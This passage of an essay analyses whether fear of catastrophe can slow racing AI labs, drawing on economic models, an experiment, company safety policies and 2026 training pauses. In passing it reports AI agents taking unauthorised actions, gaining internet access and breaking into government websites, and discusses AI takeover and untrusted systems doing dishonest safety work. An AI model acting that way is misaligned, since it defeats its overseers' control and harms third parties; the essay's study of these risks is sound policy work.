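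Faster news can even do harm. Suppose in the same example that each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. Two rational firms can agree to stop at the same time if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If it takes a little less, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 periods, because a firm can then expect a rational rival to follow soon. Better monitoring therefore helps most reliably when it is very fast or when the firms already trust each other fairly well.

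These results change if the danger remains after the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that even a severe hazard then cannot end the race if it stays constant as the technology advances. A firm that stopped would give up growth without becoming safer. A higher level of permanent danger prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pause is still worthwhile despite continuing danger, because safety catches up in the meantime.

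### What the prize adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would if they chose one pace together. Gan models the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable.

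A slower lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, but it reaches each level with more safety knowledge. If the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, each month of delay reduces the total hazard. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be before a lab will accept one more month of delay.

If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the labs' only reason to hurry would be that they value later profits less. A reduction of 0.25 percentage points in total hazard would be enough to justify a month's delay. Without a rule, two further considerations make each lab less willing to wait:

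- A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. This raises the required reduction to 0.75 points.
- A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. This adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

When every lab speeds up equally, none improves its chance of winning the prize. They all arrive sooner and with less safety knowledge.

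| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a halt at first. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the 69 months that share is more than all the computing power a lab had at the start. Less drastic rules reduce the risk less, and the best rule that delays the labs by at most a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

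Racing leads to a chance of catastrophe 69 percentage points higher than the common rule does. Removing the prize for speed closes 63 of those points, or over 90% of the gap. But the two causes reinforce each other, so the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the harm its own research causes, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% with the prize still in place. Removing the prize after that would account for only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65%.

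The common rule also does not set the best pace for society. It maximises the labs' joint profits, and the labs, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, ignore everyone else's losses.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, not predictions from it. They come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2040*, a proposal for an international slowdown. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and stresses its uncertainty. The same example also includes the number of companies, three, and a 40% risk under a system in which outside assessors judge how dangerous each company's work is. Gan instead applies that 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and uses it to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger.

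Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then chooses how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the labs race at exactly the assumed pace. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to be worth for competition to make the period last 18 months, not that competition would do so.

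The results for the common rule depend less directly on the example, but they depend heavily on how much safety research can achieve. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. If it were a quarter less effective than Gan assumes, the racing labs would devote 95% of their computing power to capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%.

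When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, a common rule for all labs still reduces the chance to about 4%. But the prize then explains only 44% of the gap on average, and the larger part comes from the harm to other labs that each lab ignores when it makes its own decisions.

The calibration breaks down in some cases:

- If the period at full speed would last less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes the labs choose the assumed 50%. If the reward stays at its original strength, they race at the maximum.
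- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, the labs would exceed the assumed pace even with no prize at all.
- If a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%, the assumed pace again cannot be an equilibrium.

The limit of 11.8% matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than Gan's figure. Still, anyone who puts the risk from such a race at 10% cannot use this calibration to attribute it to the prize.

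The labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers during the period, so they sometimes put 95% of their computing power into research and leave none for customers. A real company that needs revenue to pay for its computers would find that hard to do, so these extreme cases probably overstate how fast companies would go.

### More labs, open research and one careful lab

In Gan's model, adding labs speeds up the race if the total danger at any given shared pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. Two labs then put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five put in 95% and face an 81% chance. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. This fits what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues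 found about firms with limited resources.

Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without enforcement, if each published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by going faster. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab would bear the full danger of its own work. This is an idealised case, because a lab that publishes late keeps a head start for a while, and one that does some of its research privately has a reason to race again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, as well as criminals and other people who might misuse them. The model leaves out all of these groups, so it doesn't show whether open publication would be safe overall.

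One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three labs follow the same limit. A milder cut to 10% by one lab lowers the risk only to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the same cut.

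Rivals may not slow down when one lab does. Gan finds that, with three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main calibration, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the others don't respond to a small cut. The partial slowdown described above occurs only when the cut is large.

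Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect without a cap on speed. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common cap on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

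### What would have to be true for fear to be enough?

Gan's labs race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. If that risk is spread evenly over 18 months, the hazard is about 0.92 a year. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms would pace themselves at that hazard, because always racing is no longer an equilibrium above 0.25 a year. Even Gan's lower figure of 25% averages 0.19 a year, which is high enough for pacing to be possible in that example.

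The difference arises mainly because Gan's labs cannot react to one another. Each chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot promise to slow down if its rivals do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both at any moment. Real companies are somewhere in between. They can change course, but large training runs and computing contracts make this slow, and they learn about their rivals late and incompletely.

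Fear alone can end a race between companies only if the danger is large compared with the profits from going faster, and the companies believe that it is. All three models assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it, which is perhaps their least realistic assumption. If one company thinks the hazard is 0.05 a year and its rival thinks it is 0.2, the first will want to race, and the second gains little by holding back alone. The most optimistic company can therefore set the pace for everyone, and this becomes more likely as the number of companies grows.

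Each company must also think its rivals are likely to slow down, and be able to see quickly whether they have. Safety has to improve during the delay, or there is no reason to wait. These conditions could all hold for a handful of companies with outside evaluators working inside them. AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could let them slow down step by step without government involvement. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, because one company leaving could restart the race.

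Even if all these conditions held, fear might not be enough to make rivals slow down. At a hazard of 0.2 in the example, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so if two firms are already racing, neither can safely switch to pacing unless both do so together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect to be worse off for it.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A rival's progress probably harms a hostile state more than it harms a company, which means a higher β. In the example, raising β from 0.3 to 0.45 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.1 to 0.025, but racing still remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.25. Hostile states would thus benefit from pacing together at much lower levels of danger than companies would, but they could also remain stuck in a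 race that neither wants over that wider range. States probably also hide more of their work than companies do and have less reason to believe that a rival would stop.

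## What do experiments and company conduct show?

The models predict what rivals would do if they had certain aims and calculated correctly. Evidence about what rivals actually do is more limited, and comes mainly from games that volunteers play for small sums and from the records of a few companies. Those companies have written exceptions into their safety policies that apply when rivals are careless, but in 2026 they also stopped or delayed work several times while rivals were close behind.

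### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company racing another for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned a small sum each round:

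| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe player earns | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

Unsafe development could also cause a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

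The payoffs imply the following expected earnings for each player in a nine-round game. The last column shows how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so players in that group face no dilemma. In the other two groups, both players would earn far more if both were safe, yet people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

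One reason may be that a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, the move carries a 10% risk of a setback but wins the whole prize instead of half, raising a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than their rival, like the second team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

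The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles before the game, did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. People in it chose the unsafe option significantly more often than people in the other two groups. But about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups were not significant.

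### Copying a rival and falling behind

The experiment's main findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests failed. Such findings are more likely to be flukes and need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest result is that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe move by the rival would have a 65 to 70% chance after an unsafe one. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. That analysis may be too strict, because the researchers matched people at random, so a pair's overall habits may partly result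 from the two players copying each other.

There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left the participant's first choice out of the regression. For participants who had themselves just been unsafe, the estimates suggest that being behind slightly lowered the odds. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that unsafe practice provokes more unsafe practice than to the idea that laggards gamble, which Stafford and colleagues derived from their model.

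The risk in the game was also private, so a setback hurt only the player who had taken the chance. A loss of control could harm everyone, including careful developers. It is hard to guess how a shared risk would change people's choices. Some might hold back to spare their rival, while others might see less point in precautions that could not protect them from the rival's mistakes.

Finally, the researchers varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, so they could not compare people in a race with people developing the same technology alone.

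### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement is that it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

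A section on "marginal risk" adds an exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

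The reasoning behind this exception is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks. But a second misaligned system adds danger even if a rival's system is already misaligned. A careless rival is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax the precautions that keep its own models under control.

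In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates the company's practices to Californian and European rules and keeps its earlier framework as the foundation. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the earlier framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

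In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This check would happen much earlier than a model's release. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

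Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which since 2023 had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is in the lead. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed.

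These policies are direct evidence that companies expect competition to affect how careful they can be. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, since a company may never use an exception it wrote for itself. An open exception also has an advantage over a strict promise the company would quietly break under pressure, because outsiders can see the exception and object to it.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

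Companies also held back several times in 2026, for different reasons:

| When | What happened | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Government pressure |
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training | Hugging Face attack |
| Late summer | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
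| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next generation of models | No incident; the company's own judgement, and perhaps its reputation |

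Government pressure explains the first case. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. Such a request is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen on its own.

Three of the pauses followed incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training and introduced new monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. With this rule, nobody has to argue for a costly stop as a deadline approaches.

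Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of the incidents that led to the pause, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Because Anthropic disclosed the pause only afterwards, rivals could not respond by slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such delays in news make cooperation harder.

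OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives the dates of and reason for the September pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including getting into government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and resumed after 11 days.

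These pauses show that restraint is possible even in close competition. But they were short compared with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, and each came after something had visibly gone wrong. They are poor evidence that a company would pause over a danger that had not yet caused a visible failure. A company might also pause after an incident for purely commercial reasons, since a second attack on a bystander could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers.

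OpenAI may have had other reasons to slow down in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free computers for paying customers, which would offset some of the cost of a pause, though nothing shows that this was why OpenAI paused. At a staff meeting shortly before the pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating one with rival companies, but OpenAI paused alone.

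### A shelved model

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of evidence, because the company acted on test results before the model could harm any customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

Competition for customers could push a company to release such a model or to shelve it. Customers want an agent that finishes difficult work, but few want one that breaks into other people's systems to do it. Shelving the model may therefore have been good for business as well as for safety. The timing may also have helped OpenAI, which announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure to answer for the misuse of their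 models.

OpenAI's product delay was modest. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI states that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That fits the events of the autumn, but a company would also want the public and lawmakers to believe it after a summer of incidents.

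### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

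Amodei also described some delays that the company had already accepted. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will now wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model in research on better models.

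In this case, a company slowed down without an incident prompting it, a law requiring it or a promise from its rivals. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. The delay counts against the simplest version of the argument that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible.

How much this matters depends on how far the delay sets Anthropic back. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this model-based estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up until AI could do nearly all office work, it would postpone that point by about four weeks.

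Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since they are measuring different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the research that leads to dangerous AI hardly slows. In that case, Anthropic has lost business but slowed that research only slightly.

Anthropic may also have gained from the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism of the company from people who work on AI safety. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. When the market opened after Amodei's announcement, the shares rose by about 7%. If investors reward caution, the safety tax is lower than the models assume. But a single day's price is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking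 at Anthropic had spread that weekend. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also called for a law to slow the whole industry, and the delay made that call more credible.

Amodei treats reputation as part of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is true, competition for staff pushes companies towards safety, even though competition for customers does the opposite. He concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

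According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and circumstances that outsiders cannot see sometimes dictate its choices. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, its main model, for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. That delay was much longer than the one in 2026, but the two are hard to compare because the first postponed a release and the second postponed the start of training. The difference is therefore weak evidence that fiercer competition has made the company less patient.

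### The missing comparison

Measuring how much competition reduces safety would require comparing companies that have rivals with similar companies that have none. No such comparison exists, because every frontier company in 2026 had close rivals. In Gan's model, labs slow down drastically once they gain nothing by arriving first. Pauses of a few weeks by companies that are still competing cannot confirm or refute this.

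A company without rivals might still hurry, because it would have investors to satisfy and might believe that AI will cure diseases. The executives who reportedly refused closer monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were worried about release dates, which a monopoly would also have. A monopoly might even be less careful in some respects, because worried customers or employees would have no competitor to move to.

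The race may also have contributed to the pauses. If pressure to release models quickly led OpenAI to monitor its tests poorly, competition helped cause the incident that made the company pause. In that case, the pause isn't simply evidence against competitive pressure.

Public records are also biased. Companies announce their pauses and explain them in flattering terms but don't announce the tests they skip, so the records make them look more careful than they are. News coverage of accidents has the opposite bias because it rarely mentions precautions that worked.

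Outside evaluators who work inside a company could provide better evidence by recording when it shortens or drops a safety test, and whether this happens more often just after a rival's release. Their records would show whether closer competition makes the company less careful, though not what it would do without any rivals. Researchers could study the case without rivals more easily in an experiment, by having some participants play the same game alone, with the same risks and a prize that does not depend on beating anyone.

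## Does a leader that slows down alone reduce the total danger?

When Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026, no rival had promised to wait. A delay like this gives a company time to make its system safer, but it also gives rivals time to finish first. It reduces the total danger only if the first effect is larger.

### The trade-off as a formula

Let p be the risk of disaster if the leader finishes first, q the risk if a rival does, and o the chance that a rival overtakes the leader. Then

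total risk = (1 − o) × p + o × q.

Delay lowers p, because the leader does more safety work, but raises o, the chance of a rival overtaking. In an invented example, p starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its value with each month of delay, while o is zero without a delay, 10% after three months and 50% after six.

| Delay | p | o | Total risk if q = 40% | Total risk if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
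| None | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 months | 22% | 10% | 24% | 29% |
| 6 months | 16% | 50% | 28% | 53% |

If the rival is only somewhat more dangerous than the leader, a three-month delay is best, and even six months is better than none. If the rival is extremely careless, three months helps very little and six months does great harm.

With these numbers, a three-month delay lowers the total risk whatever q is. Even if a rival's victory made disaster certain (q = 100%), the total would be 29.7%. The first months of delay add little risk from a rival because it is unlikely to catch up during them. A six-month delay is safer than no delay only if q is below about 44%, and safer than a three-month delay only if q is below about 29%, which would make the rival about as safe as the leader was before it slowed down.

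In general, a further delay reduces the total risk if

(1 − o) × (fall in p) > (rise in o) × (q − p),

where o is the chance of a rival overtaking after the further delay and p is the leader's risk before it. Going from three months to six lowers p by about 6 points, but this helps only in the half of cases where the leader still finishes first, so it is worth 3 points. It also makes a rival's victory 40 points more likely. With q at 40%, such a victory is about 18 points more dangerous than the leader's, so the cost is about 7 points.

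Like the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the formula assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

### How dangerous is the rival?

Much of the case against unilateral restraint assumes a high q. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it argued that careful developers who fell behind would also lose their ability to do safety research. It called this a collective action problem, in which the total danger depends on what several developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead." But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

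A company's own estimate of q deserves some suspicion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer thinks its rivals take worse precautions and concludes that racing is the responsible choice. Several developers can believe this about one another, but they cannot all be right. In the invented example, a leader that puts q at 90% expects a three-month delay to lower the total risk by only about one point. If q is really 40%, the delay would lower it by six.

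A rival may also respond to the delay. In one equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader races to a chosen distance past the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races while it is behind, but it fears disaster too. Once the two are level, both pause if they are not too far past the threshold, so the follower does not overtake. In Gan's less encouraging model, a drastic cut by one of three labs reduces risk only about a quarter as much as the same cut by all three.

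### How long is the lead?

The chance of being overtaken depends mainly on how far behind the rival is. If a three-month delay carried a 30% chance of being overtaken instead of 10%, the total risk in the example would be 27% with q at 40%, and 42% with q at 90%. The delay would still reduce the total risk against the more careful rival but would seriously increase it against the careless one.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead that it could give up. In the example, a month of safety work lowers p only from 30% to 27%. A company in that position can therefore do little good by slowing down alone, even if it is willing to give up its whole lead.

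The answer is different for countries. If only one American company stops, the United States keeps its lead over China, but a law that slowed all American companies would use up that lead. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Mowshowitz replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. That may justify a delay of some months, but not necessarily one of several years.

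### How much safety does a month buy?

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. He believes nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), even with AI helping with the research. He concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement, because America's lead over China is far too short for such a slowdown.

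Pessimism about alignment can therefore weaken the case for a short delay. If p fell by only 2% of its value each month, a three-month delay would lower the total risk in the example from 30% to 29% if q is 40%, but raise it to 34% if q is 90%. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may see little value in one company waiting three months but a great deal in everyone waiting ten years.

Dangerous research also has to slow during those months. By Lifland's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay hardly slows that research, so it changes p and o very little and is a weak test of what a real slowdown by one company would do.

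### How much time each level of support buys

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what to do at different levels of political will. The more willing the people in charge are to act, the more time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
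| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | No fixed period, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Plan C is unilateral restraint by a company. Under Plan B, the US government secures the lead, so any slowdown could be unilateral restraint by a state. Under Plan D, a small team does as much useful safety research as it can with the computing power it has, while the company carries on. Under Plan E, the priority is persuading more people to care.

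Greenblatt puts the risk of AI systems taking over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time, since a world that could agree on Plan A would probably handle AI better in other ways. The range still shows how much Greenblatt thinks political will matters. Even so, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D rather than Plan A, because the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence there.

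### When to spend the lead

In a rough draft of an alignment supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen work out Plan C in more detail. Their roadmap is for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. Even if the company follows the plan, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

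The roadmap's main advice is to save most of the lead for late in the race. The company keeps advancing until its systems can manage AI research by themselves, including the work of making their successors safe. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing the research over to them.

A month of delay improves safety more if the leader waits to pause, because more capable systems can do more safety research in a month and researchers can study the kind of system that is actually dangerous. In the invented example, suppose that later systems would triple the speed of safety research. A three-month pause at that point would allow nine months of work at today's speed and lower p from 30% to 12%, while the same pause now would lower it to 22%.

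But the company has to reach that point first, and the roadmap accepts that it may lose control of its systems on the way. It could stop earlier, at the point where it might no longer be able to control anything smarter. Greenblatt and Larsen think the total risk is probably lower if the company accepts some of this early danger and saves the time for later. In the example, this is right if the chance of disaster on the way is below about 12%.

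The argument is sound only if untrusted systems can do good safety research. If they do poor or dishonest work and nobody notices, the later months may be no more useful than the early ones, and the company will have taken the early risk for nothing. The plan is also easy to abandon. Until the pause begins, a company that is saving its lead behaves much like one that just wants to win, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will stop. CA23 argues that Anthropic is already following a version of this strategy, in which it races to build the most capable AI it can control, uses the lead to work on alignment, and then gambles on one decisive act that would secure the future.

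Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than their plan. They think companies will tend to make their systems more capable too quickly. They also think people will try to stay in charge after they become too slow to follow the research, so control will pass to AI without anyone planning it.

A company with a very long lead can pause early and still have time for the later pause. Lifland recommends stopping early for a different reason. AI Futures Project thinks it is best to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. In its view, if China seems determined to race anyway, the United States should resume research as slowly as it can without losing. An early pause makes more sense when it might lead to an agreement, while a company with no such prospect has to use its lead time sparingly.

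### When slowing down is nearly free

A leader loses little by slowing down if its rivals depend on copying it. Suppose Chinese developers advance mainly through stolen or leaked American models and methods. If American companies slow down, there is less to copy, and the Chinese developers slow down too, so o hardly rises in the formula. The roadmap suggests that American companies in this position could match the speed at which China would advance anyway, which would give everyone more time.

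Slowing the leader to slow the rivals who copy it works only if the American companies slow down together, because a company that slows down alone still has domestic rivals that do their own research. It also relies on poor security, which is dangerous because thieves may have no interest in safety. If the leader protects its models better, rivals who relied on copying will fall further behind. Slowing down will then shrink the leader's lead, but that lead will be larger to begin with.

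Building a safe system is not enough for a low p, because it does not protect against rivals that are still building unsafe ones. The roadmap therefore has the leader keep part of its lead for after the handover. If the safety methods take little extra time or resources, the leader can give them away and expect rivals to use them. If they take a lot, rivals in a hurry will refuse them. The leader's systems would then have to stay ahead while still using those methods, sabotage the rivals, or persuade governments to restrict them.

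### The case for letting a rival overtake

A company could also stop for good and accept that someone else will finish first. The roadmap treats this as a real option, in which the company would put all its people and computers into safety research and give the results to whoever takes the lead. Giving up first place would be a sacrifice, so governments and competitors might also take the company's warnings more seriously.

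If a rival is certain to overtake the leader, the total risk is q, so stopping helps only if it makes the rival much safer or persuades a government to step in. In the invented example, the company's research and warnings would have to lower q from 40% to below 24% to do better than a three-month delay. With the careless rival, they would have to lower it from 90% to below 29%.

One objection to stopping is that rivals may use the company's methods badly or ignore them. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may well be true, but warn that it is a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay ahead. Another objection is Anthropic's claim that a developer who falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. This seems weak over a few months, since a company that stopped would still have its models and computers. It is stronger over several years, because revenue would fall and the company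 would be studying outdated systems.

A leader is unlikely to slow down alone, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen still find it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously moral choice.

### The race to the top

The argument so far assumes that a leader can do little about a rival's carelessness while staying in the race. Amodei disagrees. In his "race to the top", he argues that a careful company at the front makes its rivals more careful in three main ways. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. And its detailed public analyses of the risks help the public oversee the whole industry.

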